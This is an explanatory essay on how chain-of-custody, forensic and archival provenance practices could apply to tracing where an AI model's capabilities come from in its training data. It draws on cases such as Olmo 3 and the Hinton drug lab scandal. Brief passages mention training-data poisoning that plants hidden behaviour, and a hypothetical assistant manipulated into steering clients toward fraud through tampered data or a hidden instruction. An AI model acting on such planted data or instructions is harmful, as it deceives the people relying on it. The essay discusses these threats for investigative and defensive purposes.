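# Chain of custody and provenance records for AI training data

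## How a model is built, and what it means to trace a capability

A chain of custody is a chronological record of how an item was transferred, handled and stored, from its collection to its return or disposal. Police and laboratories keep such records for physical evidence. Archives keep a related record of an item's provenance, which means where it came from, who held it and what they did to it. Either record helps someone who was not present check that an item is what its holder claims.

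Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from trillions of words of text, most of it from the web. Many people and programs handle that text before a model learns from it. A good record of where the text came from and what was done to it might help explain how a model gained a particular ability. It is less clear how much such a record would help, because web pages exist in many copies, companies clean and rewrite them, and a finished model contains no list of what it learned from.

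In a hypothetical case, a company trains a language model mostly on English text. After the release, a linguist finds that the model can translate sentences into English from a language with only a few thousand speakers. Nobody at the company set out to teach it this. The linguist suspects the ability came from a glossary of the language's words and their English equivalents, which a schoolteacher compiled years ago and other people have since copied to five websites.

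The model and glossary in this example are invented, but the situation is realistic. *Searching for Needles in a Haystack* (Briakou, Cherry and Foster, 2023) examined the training data of PaLM, a large Google model that could translate although its makers had not deliberately given it translation examples. The paper found that the data accidentally included more than 30 million pairs of translated sentences between English and 44 other languages.

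### From web page to released model

A language model predicts how a text continues, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. The prediction depends on the model's weights, billions of numbers that training adjusts. Most companies describe their training only in outline, but the Allen Institute for AI published the data, code and intermediate results for its Olmo 3 models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the training steps in order.

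They began with a crawl, a mass download of web pages, from Common Crawl, an organisation that publishes its crawls in batches. They used 104 batches, reaching to the end of 2024. A program then extracted the text and discarded the code that lays out each page. Filtering rules removed pages from known spam and adult sites, pages that were very short or very long, pages full of symbols, and pages without English. This left 38.8 billion of the original 252.6 billion documents. Deduplication, the removal of exact and near copies, reduced the number to 9.7 billion.

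At the mixing stage, developers decide how much of each kind of text to train the model on. Ettinger and colleagues sorted the web pages by topic and by a quality score, left out much of the low-scoring text, and repeated some of the highest-scoring text up to seven times. They added scientific papers, computer code, mathematics and encyclopedia articles. They drew the training mix of 5.9 trillion tokens from a pool of 9.3 trillion.

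Pretraining comes next and is by far the largest stage of training. The model predicts the next token of a real text, and the training program adjusts the weights slightly to make the right token more likely. This process repeats over trillions of tokens. The program periodically saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint. After pretraining, Olmo 3 went through a shorter stage on 100 billion tokens chosen to improve mathematics, coding and question answering. Much of this text was synthetic, meaning that another model had written or rewritten it. Olmo 3 then went through a stage of training on long documents.

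Post-training turns the result into a model that answers questions. Developers fine-tune the model on example answers, train it to favour better answers over worse ones, and use reinforcement learning, in which it practises on tasks they can score. For the larger Olmo 3 model, with 32 billion weights, the whole sequence took about 56 days on 1,024 graphics processors, at an estimated cost of $2.75 million. That is cheap for the industry, but far too expensive to repeat for every suspect document, leaving that document out each time.

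Developers differ a good deal in how much of a finished model they make public. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes closed models, which customers reach only through the company's servers, from open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and open-source models, whose developers also publish the data and the training recipe. Releases described as "open" often contain less than the word suggests. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) lists what is often missing: the exact data mixture, the filtering pipeline, the order of training, the logs, the intermediate checkpoints and the sources that the developers rejected. The linguist would want the rejected sources as much as anything else on the list, since they could rule out the glossary.

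Olmo 3 is about as open as releases get, but Ettinger and colleagues note that the training mixes they published are reconstructions of the data that the training runs sampled. The reconstructions may well be accurate, but they were made afterward, whereas police and laboratories keep a chain of custody by recording each transfer when it happens.

### Hashes and manifests

A hash helps people keep track of data files. It is a short number that a program computes from a file, and it almost certainly changes if any part of the file changes. Suppose the company computed a hash of the glossary page on the day of the crawl. If the stored file gives the same hash two years later, almost certainly nobody has altered it. If someone has corrected a single misspelt word, the hash will be completely different, and it won't show how small the correction was.

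A manifest is a list of the files or documents in a dataset, usually with a hash for each. An inspector can check a copy of the dataset against the manifest to find any file that someone has changed, added or removed. Hashing the manifest itself gives one short number that stands for the entire collection. Checkpoints can be hashed too. Donaghy and colleagues built their model OPEN-1B so that outsiders could check its training. They fixed the order of the data with manifests and a seed (a starting number for the random choices), and published a hash for each of the 80,957 steps of the run.

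A matching hash establishes integrity, meaning that the file has not changed since someone computed the hash. It doesn't show whether the schoolteacher really wrote the glossary, which is a question of authenticity, or whether the translations are any good. A company that first hashes its data after a dispute has begun can show only that the files have not changed since then.

### What counts as a capability

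A capability here means something a model can do, as measured by a stated test under stated conditions. Small changes in those conditions can change the result, so a claim like "the model can translate the language" is too loose to trace.

Briakou and colleagues asked PaLM to translate out of English and changed only the label that told it which language to write, from the English name ("French:") to the language's own name ("Français:"). Across 44 languages, the average score rose by about 14 points on chrF, a 100-point scale that measures how many letter sequences a translation shares with a human one. Most of the gain came from the model writing in the right language more often. Anyone who had tested PaLM with only the English labels would have badly underestimated its ability to translate, and might have tried to explain a weakness that was partly caused by the test.

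The direction of translation can matter even more. *Just Go Parallel* (Qorib, Li and Ng, 2025) trained small models of 1.1 billion weights and gave one of them English-to-Indonesian sentence pairs at the end of its training. Translating from English into Indonesian, that model scored 44 out of 100 on BLEU, a similar measure based on shared word sequences. From Indonesian into English it scored 0.07, lower than a model trained without any deliberately included translation pairs. We can't usefully say whether the model "knows" Indonesian without naming the test.

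For the glossary case, a reasonable test would use 200 short sentences that a speaker of the language wrote after the crawl ended, so they cannot be in the training data. The model translates them into English from one fixed prompt with no worked examples, and the linguist records which version of the model she used. Web search has to be off, or the model could look up the glossary. The linguist then has to explain the model's score on those sentences. There is already reason to doubt that the glossary is the source, since it lists words and the test requires translating whole sentences.

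### Why people want to trace capabilities

A harmless translation skill is merely interesting, but if a model gave competent help with growing a dangerous pathogen, its developer would want to know which documents to remove before training the next model.

If the questions of a public test have leaked into a model's training data, a high score may reflect memory rather than skill. Ettinger and colleagues point to a strange effect of such leaks in reinforcement learning, where spurious rewards seemed to improve models as much as correct ones did. This can happen when the models were trained on the test questions earlier, which researchers could not easily check if the training data was undisclosed. The Olmo team gives this as one reason for releasing a fully open setup for such experiments.

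An attacker can also plant training data. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) describes a hypothetical incident in which a financial firm's AI assistant begins to steer clients toward a fraudulent product. Someone may have added bad examples to the fine-tuning data, tampered with the documents the assistant consults while it works, or hidden an instruction in its input. An investigator has to consider the last two possibilities before blaming the training, because records of the training data would not reveal either one.

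Copyright disputes have produced some of the most detailed public accounts of how companies handle training data. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors sued the maker of Claude over copies of their books. The court's *Order on Fair Use* describes how Anthropic built a central library from pirated and purchased books, copied subsets of it into "data mixes", and trained models on those mixes, while keeping the library as a general resource. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's case summary, *Bartz v Anthropic PBC* (2025), the authors did not allege that Claude had given users any infringing text. They objected to the copying, so nobody had to show what any one book had taught the model. In a similar case against OpenAI and Microsoft, both sides have filed their final briefs and the court will schedule a hearing, according to the Authors Guild's *Fair Use Goes to the Judge* (2026).

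### Three questions that people run together

A claim such as "the model learned the language from that glossary" contains three separate claims, and each needs its own evidence.

- Do the data match their record?
- Did the developer train the model on them?
- Did they cause the capability?

Suppose the company opens its files to the linguist. The manifest lists the glossary page, with the address of one of the five websites and the date of the crawl, and the hash matches, so the data are what the record describes. But the model may never have been trained on them. In Olmo 3, the pool of cleaned web text held 9.67 billion documents and the pretraining mix held 3.15 billion, so about two thirds of the cleaned web pages never reached pretraining. Similarly, a book could be in Anthropic's library without being in any particular mix.

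Someone who follows a published training recipe exactly will usually end up with slightly different weights, because computers round numbers as they add them and different machines add them in different orders. Donaghy and colleagues argue that an outsider therefore cannot tell a run that used only the disclosed data from one that included a few undisclosed documents, and a few can be enough to plant a hidden behaviour.

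Even if a reliable training log shows that the glossary did go in, it may have had little to do with the skill. Qorib and colleagues gave models translation pairs at different points in training. Models that got the pairs at the start learned to translate, then lost the ability completely once the pairs ran out and ordinary text took over. Models that got nearly the same pairs at the end translated well. Each experiment was run only once, on small models, but the difference is large. If a log lists the pairs but not their position in training, a reader can't tell from it whether the model can translate.

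*The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining* (Shao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest real counterpart to the glossary case. The researchers trained models from scratch on English paired with French, German or Spanish, with and without the roughly 2% of documents that contain two languages. Without those documents, the average translation score fell from 22.3 to 9.8 BLEU, while most other skills barely changed. Putting back only the documents in which one language translates the other, such as dictionaries and translated web pages, raised the score to 20.2. Putting back only those that switch between languages without translating raised it to just 12.4, even though they were about five times as common, so most of the translation skill depended on the documents containing translations.

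So a dictionary-like source can matter far more than its size suggests, which gives the linguist's theory some support but falls well short of confirming it. Shao and colleagues worked with major European languages, tens of billions of tokens of each, and models of 1.35 billion weights. Model size alone can change the result. When Briakou and colleagues removed the translation pairs they had detected, models with 1 billion weights lost an average of 7.4 BLEU points when translating from widely used languages into English. At 8 billion weights, the losses were smaller, often 2 to 3 points.

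A failed check does not settle the later questions either. If someone edited the glossary file after the crawl, its hash will not match, but all of the model's ability in the language may still come from the edited version.

The linguist works outside the company. She can run her 200 sentences, and she can save and hash what the five websites show today, but the company holds the manifest, the mix and the training log. Dehghantanha and Homayoun regard this as normal for an outside investigator. Training data and their history, they say, are often the most informative evidence of where a behaviour came from, and often the hardest to get. Even with access, the methods that link behaviour to particular data are, in their words, "forensic indicators rather than automatic proof of causality".

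## What chain of custody proves in forensic practice

A jury in a drug case has much the same problem as the linguist. The jurors did not see the police find the powder, and many people have handled it since. The prosecution has to persuade them that the powder the chemist tested is the powder the police took from the defendant, and it usually does so with a chain of custody.

The standard definition of chain of custody comes from ISO 21043-1:2025, an international vocabulary for forensic science. Under this definition, the record runs from an item's collection to its return or disposal. NIST, the US standards institute, reproduces the definition in *Chain Of Custody*, an entry in a lexicon on its website.

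### What goes into the record

The NIST/NIJ Evidence Management Steering Committee's *Evidence Management Steering Committee Report* (2025) lists the minimum contents of a custody record:

- a unique identifier, the case number, the type and number of items, and a short description
- the names of the person who collected the item and of everyone who later received or transferred it
- the date and time of collection, of each later movement, and of each opening and closing of the package
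- the place of collection and each place of storage, down to the shelf
- the reason for holding the item

The committee also expects the record to cover what people do to the item, including any smaller sample they take from it, and what finally happens to it. Organisations are least likely to record reasons. In a 2021 survey of 1,443 people, most of them evidence handlers, 96% said their organisation recorded movements, but only 66% said it recorded why an item moved. Without a recorded reason, a sample taken from the safe for an urgent test looks the same in the log as one taken without permission.

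### One sample's path

In April 2011 Boston police arrested Rakim Scott on an outstanding warrant. At the station they found him trying to hide five plastic bags of what looked like crack cocaine, according to the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's *Commonwealth v. Scott* (2014). The bags went to the state drug laboratory at the William A. Hinton State Laboratory Institute, which received about 50,000 samples a year. The Massachusetts Office of the Inspector General's *Investigation of the Drug Laboratory at the William A. Hinton State Laboratory* (2014) describes the path a sample was supposed to take there.

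A police officer handed in the sample at a window. An evidence officer weighed and examined it while the police officer watched, put it in an envelope with a barcode and a number, and wrote the number on a receipt. The evidence officer then entered the details in a database, filled out a "control card" to travel with the sample, and locked the envelope in a safe.

When a chemist was ready for the sample, an evidence officer scanned the barcode and selected the chemist's name, and both of them initialled a logbook. This primary chemist ran simple bench tests, such as adding a chemical and watching for a change of colour. These tests leave no machine printout to review. The primary chemist also prepared a small portion for a second chemist, who tested it with more exact instruments. The two compared results and signed a certificate in front of a notary. The rest of the sample went back to the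 safe and then to the police.

Chemists use up the powder they test, so the jury can't see the exact powder that the certificate describes. It gets the leftover powder, the certificate and the records that connect them. It has to infer that the tested portion came from this bag and that the rest of the bag is the same substance. Courts accept the second inference fairly readily. In North Carolina, a positive test on a sample allows the prosecution to introduce the whole quantity as the illegal drug, according to the UNC School of Government's *Real Evidence*. The Inspector General was stricter, and faulted the Hinton laboratory for not consistently using a valid statistical method to estimate the weight of drugs in some trafficking cases.

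### When American courts require a chain

American courts require a chain of custody only for some objects. Federal Rule of Evidence 901(a) requires only enough evidence to support a finding that an item is what the party offering it claims. If the object is distinctive, testimony from a witness who recognises it is often enough. *Chain of Custody and Identification of Real Evidence* (Giannelli, 1983) describes a leather button top with a whale on it, which police found at the scene of a burglary. The buttons on the defendant's coat were so unusual that the court accepted the match. A pistol with a serial number is just as easy to identify.

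Powder is fungible, meaning that nobody can tell it by sight from other powder of the same kind. The New York State Unified Court System's *Chain of Custody*, a jury instruction, explains that someone could substitute another object for fungible evidence or change its condition. Jurors may therefore consider how long any gaps in custody lasted and whether anyone has explained them.

A distinctive object may still need a chain of custody if it can change or if the case depends on a test. Under *United States v. Courts*, simple recognition can be used only for items that are both easy to identify and fairly resistant to change. In *United States v. Lane*, a federal appeals court recalled an earlier case in which the arresting officer took a urine sample and sent off a bottle, and a chemist tested a bottle with the accused's name on it. The proof of custody failed because the government never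 showed that it was the same bottle.

Cash can fall into either category. Giannelli describes *State v. Conley*, an Ohio case in which the police recorded the serial numbers of banknotes and then used them to buy LSD. The court held that the chain for the notes ran from the marking to the trial, where a witness identified them. The chain for the drugs had to run only from the seizure to the chemical analysis, because the analysis was what made the drugs relevant. If the police had lost the drugs the day after the analysis, the chemist's testimony would still have stood. By the same reasoning, a chain for the schoolteacher's glossary would have to run until the training program read the file. If the company deleted the file afterward, the chain would still be complete, although nobody could check the file again.

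The Fourth Circuit's decision in *United States v. Howard-Arias* (1982) is often quoted on how complete a chain of custody must be. According to Quimbee's summary of the case, the Coast Guard found marijuana on a disabled fishing trawler off Virginia and tried to tow the boat to shore, but it sank. Officers retrieved about 240 bales and handed them to federal drug agents at the port.

The court held that a missing link does not keep evidence out if there is enough other proof that it is what it is claimed to be. The test is whether the testimony makes it "improbable" that someone exchanged the original item or tampered with it. A later court repeated this test in a passage that the legal research service Alexi reproduces. In another case Giannelli cites, a chief chemist who had briefly held an envelope of heroin never testified. The court admitted the heroin anyway, because the seal was unbroken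 when the next chemist received the envelope.

Most gaps in a chain of custody affect the weight of the evidence, which is how far the jury believes it, rather than its admissibility, which is whether the jury may consider it. In the first footnote of *Melendez-Diaz v. Massachusetts* (2009), the U.S. Supreme Court wrote that the prosecution must establish the chain but need not call everyone who touched the item as a witness, and that gaps "normally go to the weight of the evidence rather than its admissibility".

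Courts are lenient in other ways too. Without evidence to the contrary, they presume that public officers did their jobs properly, which doesn't obviously help a private AI company keeping records of its own data. Giannelli thinks most courts are probably stricter about fungible evidence, but judges still admit a good deal of it. In one North Carolina case that the UNC School of Government describes, the court admitted suspected cocaine that a detective had handled with his bare hands. So a judge's decision to admit an item is rather weak evidence that people looked after it well.

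### Is a file with a hash fungible?

Police who seize a phone usually work on a copy. *Digital Evidence Preservation* (Guttman, White and Walraven, 2022) describes the best kind of copy, a forensic image, which reproduces the data bit for bit, including deleted text and hidden details such as creation dates. An examiner computes a hash of the image and stores the hash separately, so that later copies can be checked against it.

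Since December 2017, Federal Rule of Evidence 902(14) has let a party authenticate copied data more easily in court, using a written certificate from a qualified person who verified the copy by "a process of digital identification", which in practice usually means comparing hashes. The party must give the other side reasonable notice and a chance to inspect the certificate and the data.

In an example from *How Two New Rules for Self Authentication Will Save You Time* (2016), a technician in San Diego copies a suspect's phone, checks the copy with a hash and sends it to a colleague in Atlanta, who finds incriminating text messages. Before the rule, both technicians had to testify. Now the first can send a certificate instead, unless the defence disputes the copying process. The defence can still object to the messages as hearsay or argue that somebody else wrote them. The article also describes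 a prosecution based on Facebook chats from an account in the name "Billy Button". The court relied on evidence such as the defendant's statement to the police and the testimony of victims who had met him to link him to the account.

Lawyers have not settled whether a file with a hash is more like distinctive evidence, such as the whale button, or fungible evidence, such as the powder. The best answer is probably that the file's content is distinctive but its copies are fungible.

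A hash identifies a file's contents much as a recorded serial number identifies a banknote. If the linguist's file matches a hash that the company recorded on the day of the crawl, she can show that the contents have not changed without interviewing everyone who has stored the file since. Before the first hash was recorded, though, someone could have swapped the file as easily as a powder.

If five websites host identical files, all five files have the same hash, and nothing in them shows which site the crawler visited or when. An investigator needs a custody record for that. The source makes no difference to what the text was or what a model would learn from it, but she needs to know it to work out how many of the copies the company collected, or which site the company should leave out of its next crawl.

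The stored hash also needs protection. Guttman and colleagues point out that someone could alter a file before anyone hashes it, or alter it later and replace the old hash with a new one. A forger can also construct two versions of a file that have the same hash under MD5 or SHA-1, two older hashing methods. Guttman and colleagues recommend using newer methods, hashing files as close to the time of collection as possible, and keeping the hashes where people with access to the evidence cannot change them.

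A hash mismatch does not by itself prove tampering, because a disk error can also cause one. An examiner who has also hashed the file in blocks can find which blocks changed and treat only those as suspect.

### Before collection and after analysis

A custody record starts at collection, so it cannot show where an item was before that. Some Indiana courts require no account of an object before the police have it because, they reason, the state cannot answer for what it did not hold. Giannelli thinks this misses the purpose of proving custody, which is to show that the evidence is relevant. If a gun matters because someone used it in a crime, the prosecution has to connect it to the crime somehow, whoever had it in between.

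The glossary was collected when it was crawled. A perfect record from that day on would not show who compiled it or whether a website had changed it before then. Archivists, who also use the term "custody", are much more interested in that earlier history.

A custody record also can't show that the analysis was right. The Hinton laboratory is an example of this on a very large scale. The first signature on the certificate for Rakim Scott's five bags was Annie Dookhan's. She worked at the laboratory as a chemist from 2003 to 2012.

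Dookhan later admitted to two to three years of "dry labbing", in which she grouped samples that looked alike, tested a few, and reported results as if she had tested them all. According to the magazine Distillations, she tested roughly one fifth. For the rest, she could copy the police officer's guess from the control card, so a document meant to track the sample made it easier to fake the result. She also admitted contaminating samples, and on at least a few occasions turned a negative into a positive. The second chemist did not necessarily catch this, because the primary chemist prepared the portion for the second test. If that portion was contaminated, even a properly run test would give the wrong result for the bag.

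Staff used custody records to catch Dookhan breaking the custody rules. In June 2011 a supervisor discovered that about 90 samples had been improperly removed from the evidence safe, and the laboratory concluded that Dookhan had taken them and forged an evidence officer's initials in the logbook. An inquiry by the state's Department of Public Health (MDPH) found that staff had spotted the irregular paperwork quickly. The laboratory took her off testing that month, but by then she had been faking tests for years on samples she had signed out normally.

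The laboratory's records also had problems unrelated to her fraud. For 2006 to 2012, the Inspector General found 769 samples with complete database entries but no chemist's initials in the logbook. Every chemist's key that investigators could try opened the safe's original lock. Users who tried to edit a locked database record got a warning that only a supervisor could continue, but they could continue by pressing "Yes". Even so, the Inspector General found that the samples with missing initials had gone to a chemist, come back and been returned to the police. At this laboratory, the completeness of the log was a poor guide to whether a result was false.

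The records did contain a clue in the number of samples Dookhan received. Most chemists asked for 25 samples at a time, but the evidence office often gave Dookhan 60 to 80, and as many as 119 in a day. The database could have produced a report showing which chemist had which samples, but neither the evidence office nor the supervisors kept track.

Dookhan told investigators that she might not be able to say which samples she had tested properly. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court therefore did not require defendants to prove misconduct in their own cases. Courts had to presume misconduct if Dookhan had signed the certificate as one of the two chemists. Scott still had to show a reasonable probability that he would not have admitted to the facts had he known of her misconduct. By one estimate, Dookhan had been involved in more than 40,000 cases. In April 2017 the court announced that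 it had dismissed 21,587 of them (Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court, *Supreme Judicial Court Dismisses Over 21,000 Cases Affected by the Breach*, 2017).

### Timing, names and opponents

Investigators could use the records to identify the cases Dookhan had worked on, but not to tell her real tests from her invented ones. They went through about 3.5 million laboratory documents to find everyone affected, which was possible because chemists had signed the certificates with their own names. If the certificates had carried only the laboratory's stamp, every case from those years would have been equally suspect.

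Custody entries should be made at the handover, because people later fill gaps with what they assume happened. One evidence officer at Hinton occasionally left a Post-it note in the logbook to remind a chemist to sign late for a sample. When the database listed no primary chemist for a sample, a supervisor assumed a computer glitch was the cause and told staff to type the name in. The repaired entries then looked the same as those made at the handover.

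The third safeguard is an opponent with a reason to look for mistakes. The certificates in *Melendez-Diaz* came from the same state institute, two years before Dookhan joined it, and stated little more than the substance's weight and that it contained cocaine. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the defendant had a right to question the analysts in person. That right did little to help Scott, who admitted to the facts in September 2011, before the public knew about Dookhan, and so had no trial at which to question her.

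An opponent also needs something to examine. The Inspector General found that the laboratory had not told the parties in criminal cases about extra tests with inconsistent results, and began retesting about 2,000 samples. Retesting is possible only if someone kept the material. Giannelli reports that Colorado's highest court upheld the exclusion of evidence about a severed fingertip because the police had not preserved the fingertip for the defence to examine. A defendant who doubts a chemist can ask another to test what is left in the bag, but the linguist can do the equivalent only if the company kept the file it trained on and lets her see it.

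## How archives and data standards record origin and change

During the French Revolution, the new government brought royal charters, court files, monastery papers and the archives of exiled princes together in one Paris depository, the Archives nationales. Its first two directors treated these records as a single collection and sorted them into legislative, administrative, property and judicial papers, with a fifth division for documents they considered historically interesting. Duchein (1983) writes in *Theoretical Principles and Practical Problems of Respect des fonds in Archival Science* that in many cases nobody could tell afterward where a document had come from.

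On 24 April 1841 Natalis de Wailly, who ran the archives section of the French interior ministry, instructed the ministry's local archives to keep together all the documents that came from one body, family or person. He called such a group a *fonds*. Documents that merely mentioned the body did not belong in its fonds. Archivists now call this rule the principle of provenance.

A second rule, original order, requires archivists to leave the records in the arrangement their creator used. *The Archival Paradigm*, a report from the American library council CLIR, says the Prussian State Archives put both rules into its regulations in 1881. Three Dutch archivists included them in an influential manual in 1898. The three considered original order the most important rule of all, according to Cook's *What is Past is Prologue*.

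Both rules assume that a document gets part of its meaning from the documents around it. A map in the files of an exploring expedition is evidence about the expedition, and it loses much of its interest if an archivist moves it to a general map collection. Similarly, a reader who finds the glossary on the schoolteacher's own website, beside her lessons, can judge what it is for and how far to trust it. That is much harder if the glossary is a loose text among billions. The rules also help archivists decide where to file a document. An architect's plan could go under the architect's name or the building's, but it has only one place in the city's file on the construction.

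The boundary between one fonds and another is less clear. A ministry contains directorates, which contain offices, and all of them create records. Duchein suggests that a body has its own fonds if it has a legal existence, defined powers, and a head who can decide at least some matters alone. In 1966 the archivist Peter Scott raised the deeper problem that archives often have several creators, whose functions change, merge and disappear. *Provenance in the Archives* (Michetti, 2017) traces how the official definition of provenance changed as a result. In 1994 the International Council on Archives defined it as the organisation or person that created or used the records. By 2007 the council defined it as the relationships between records, the people and organisations that handled them, and the functions that made them necessary. The newer definition suits a web page much better, because one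 person may write the page, another host it and a third copy it.

### Jenkinson's unbroken custody

Hilary Jenkinson worked at Britain's Public Record Office from 1906 to 1954 and published a manual for archivists in 1922. He trusted archives because their creators had made them to get work done, not to persuade later readers. He thought archivists could keep them trustworthy only by passing them on "without adding or taking away, physically or morally, anything" (quoted by CLIR).

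Jenkinson held that custody must pass unbroken from a record's creator through the creator's legitimate successors, which might include an archive. According to the Society of American Archivists' summary, Jenkinson reasoned that a body has an interest in keeping its own records free from tampering. Jenkinson's chain of custody therefore begins when someone makes the record, unlike a forensic chain.

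Creators do not always have that interest. Cook notes that people altered First World War archives to make Field Marshal Douglas Haig look less responsible for the slaughter on the Western Front. Jenkinson also wanted administrators, not archivists, to choose which records to destroy, because he thought an archivist's choices would make the remaining records less impartial. Cook objects that this would let a president such as Richard Nixon destroy the evidence against him. An AI company that decides which training files to keep could also destroy evidence against itself.

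According to the Society of American Archivists, the archivist T. R. Schellenberg found continuous custody unworkable for the US National Archives, but he still thought that to protect records, the archive had to hold them after they arrived.

In practice, even Jenkinson allowed some changes. Eastwood (2004), in *Jenkinson's Writings on Some Enduring Archival Themes*, cites an account of Jenkinson's years reorganising the Public Record Office. When staff rebound old volumes, he insisted that they put the old labels into the new bindings, save evidence such as filing strings, and keep an accurate record of the work. A later reader could therefore find out how the volumes had changed.

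### Why digital records need a different answer

A paper letter can stay readable in a box for a century, but digital storage decays and software goes out of date. An archive therefore has to keep copying its digital files and converting them to new formats so that they can still be opened. Duranti's *From Digital Diplomatics to Digital Records Forensics* argues that there are no digital originals, because closing a record for the first time destroys the original and every later opening makes a copy. Once an archive converts a file, it can no longer cite unbroken custody as proof that the file is unchanged, because the custodian changed it.

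InterPARES, an international research project, studied more than thirty electronic record systems, including ones for accounting, patents and student registration, to find out what could replace that proof. The resulting *Requirements for Assessing and Maintaining the Authenticity of Electronic Records* (2002) bases authenticity on identity and integrity. A record's identity consists of the facts that distinguish it from other records, such as its author, addressee, date, subject and links to related records. The record has integrity if its intended message is complete and unaltered, even if the bits have changed.

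What counts as part of the message depends on the record. An authentic copy of an email may need only the text, the names and the date. A copy of a map has to keep its colours and layout, but the archive may save it in a different image format. This standard of integrity is looser than a hash check, which detects any change to the file.

To make up for this, the archive has to document each conversion. Under the InterPARES requirements, it records:

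- the date and the person responsible
- how the new copy relates to the record the archive received
- how the conversion affected the record's form, content, accessibility and use
- any known failure to reproduce the elements that express the record's identity and integrity, in a place where users can easily find it

The archive's general description of the fonds must also cover how its records have changed since their creation. If this doesn't provide enough evidence, an archivist can compare the record with copies kept elsewhere, study the system's logs, or ask a trusted third party to testify. The linguist could compare the glossary with the schoolteacher's own copy herself.

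Duranti describes forensic examiners' first principle as non-interference. Collecting and analysing evidence should not change it, and any unavoidable change must be identifiable. A custody form may record that a chemist took a sample, but an examiner who finds an unexplained difference has to consider tampering. Archivists, by contrast, expect a file to differ from its earlier versions and treat a documented conversion as a legitimate part of its history. Their approach is more useful for training data because developers routinely strip and rewrite web pages before training a model on them.

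Recording the effect of a conversion requires someone to judge which parts of a document matter. Suppose a program converts the glossary's two columns to plain text by printing all the words first and all the English equivalents afterward. Every word survives, but the text no longer shows which equivalent belongs to which word, which was the glossary's purpose. A log entry reading "converted to text" would be true but would omit this loss. InterPARES asks for a record of each conversion and its effect, which the linguist needs to know here.

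### Does the archive have to hold the records?

InterPARES kept the part of Jenkinson's rule that requires an archive's custody of records to be unbroken once it receives them. Archivists who take a "post-custodial" view, which is associated with Cook, put less weight on possession. They would rather help design the systems in which people make records, and may leave the records with their creators.

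Cook argues that archivists should concentrate more on the process that creates records and less on the finished product. The Dutch archivists writing in 1898 had worked with stable offices, where the filing system roughly matched the organisation. In a modern organisation, many systems in many offices hold parts of the same work, so archivists can no longer tell from the files alone who did what. CLIR quotes two Australian archivists, Frank Upward and Sue McKemmish, who made a similar point in 1994. They argued that the context of a record includes the activity that produced it, and that an organisation chart is not enough to explain that activity.

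There is a good case for the post-custodial view when collections of data are large and change fast, because an outside archive might receive them years late, after the engineers who could explain them have left. But under this approach, the records stay with the party that may have the most reason to alter them. An outside custodian can protect a record only from the day it arrives, so neither approach is sufficient alone. InterPARES tries to combine them in what it calls a "chain of preservation", a set of controls that starts when someone creates a record and continues for as long as the record exists.

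### A provenance graph for one web page

Archivists usually describe provenance in prose, which a computer cannot easily search. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, published *PROV-DM* (Moreau and Missier, 2013), a general model for recording provenance as a graph. The model has three basic types. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file. An activity happens over a period of time and acts on entities or produces them. An agent is a person, organisation or program with some responsibility for what happened.

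The model handles change by fixing some aspects of each entity. In one of its examples, the BBC's news page on 3 April 2012 and the same page on 4 April are two different entities. A crawler that visited the glossary twice might likewise have saved two different entities.

Suppose a company's crawler saves the glossary page, a second program strips out the markup (the code that lays out the page), and a filter lets the remaining text into a corpus. In the model's notation, the core of the record is:

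```
used(crawl, page)
wasGeneratedBy(copy, crawl)
wasDerivedFrom(copy, page)

used(strip, copy)
wasGeneratedBy(text, strip)
wasDerivedFrom(text, copy)

used(filter, text)
wasGeneratedBy(corpus, filter)
wasDerivedFrom(corpus, text)

wasAssociatedWith(crawl, company)
```

Here `crawl`, `strip` and `filter` are activities, the company is an agent, and everything else is an entity. The first three lines mean that the crawl used the live page and generated a saved copy, which derives from the page. The last line records that the company was responsible for the crawl. The company can attach a time to each use and generation, and a hash to each file. An investigator can follow the "was derived from" lines back from the corpus, through the text and the saved copy, to the page.

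Those lines add to the graph's record of what each activity used and generated, because an activity can use something that does not go into its output. Moreau and Missier give the example of a painter who mixes some paint and never puts it on the canvas. The activity used the paint and generated the painting, but we would not normally say that the painting derives from that paint. Similarly, a filter reads the pages it rejects. If it had rejected the glossary, the lines `used(filter, text)` and `wasGeneratedBy(corpus, filter)` would still be true, and only the derivation line would be missing. An investigator who had only the first two could wrongly conclude that the glossary was in the corpus.

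The standard has no test for when one thing derives from another, so whoever writes the graph must decide on some other basis. A company could correctly add a line stating that its model derives from the corpus, but the line would not show that the glossary taught the model to translate.

A provenance graph can be false, so PROV lets people group statements and record who made them and when. An investigator can then distinguish a graph that a crawler wrote as it worked from one that an employee pieced together after a complaint. PROV is general-purpose, and developers also have more specialised formats for AI data.

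### Five properties that can come apart

People often use "provenance" loosely for everything in this section. The glossary could have any one of the following properties and lack another.

| What holds | What fails | Hypothetical case |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of custody | Authenticity | The company logged every transfer after the crawl, but the website had copied the glossary from a published dictionary and put the schoolteacher's name on it. |
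| Provenance | Integrity | The records name the author, every later holder, and the editor who corrected six entries last year. The file is no longer the one the author finished. |
| Lineage | The rest of provenance | The records show which crawl the corpus came from, but not who wrote the page or who copied it to the website. |
| Integrity | Chain of custody | The file still matches a hash that the company published on the day of the crawl, but nobody recorded who stored it in the meantime. |
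| Authenticity | Lineage | The schoolteacher recognises the text as her glossary, but nobody can tell which dataset it came from. |

These failures matter to different people. The false name in the first row would matter a great deal to the dictionary's publisher. The linguist could manage without the author's name, but she needs to know what the text looked like after the last program changed it.

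## What crawling, filtering and deduplication do to a document's record

A web page passes through several programs on its way into a corpus. The developers want clean text, and much of the page's provenance is lost in producing it. By the time the page reaches a training mix, the company may have only its text and one URL, unless someone decided early on to keep more of its record.

### An address is not its content

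A dataset of captioned images is often just a list of web addresses with a caption for each, because storing and sharing the images would be expensive or raise privacy and copyright problems. Anyone who wants to train on the images downloads them from those addresses, perhaps years after the maintainer made the list.

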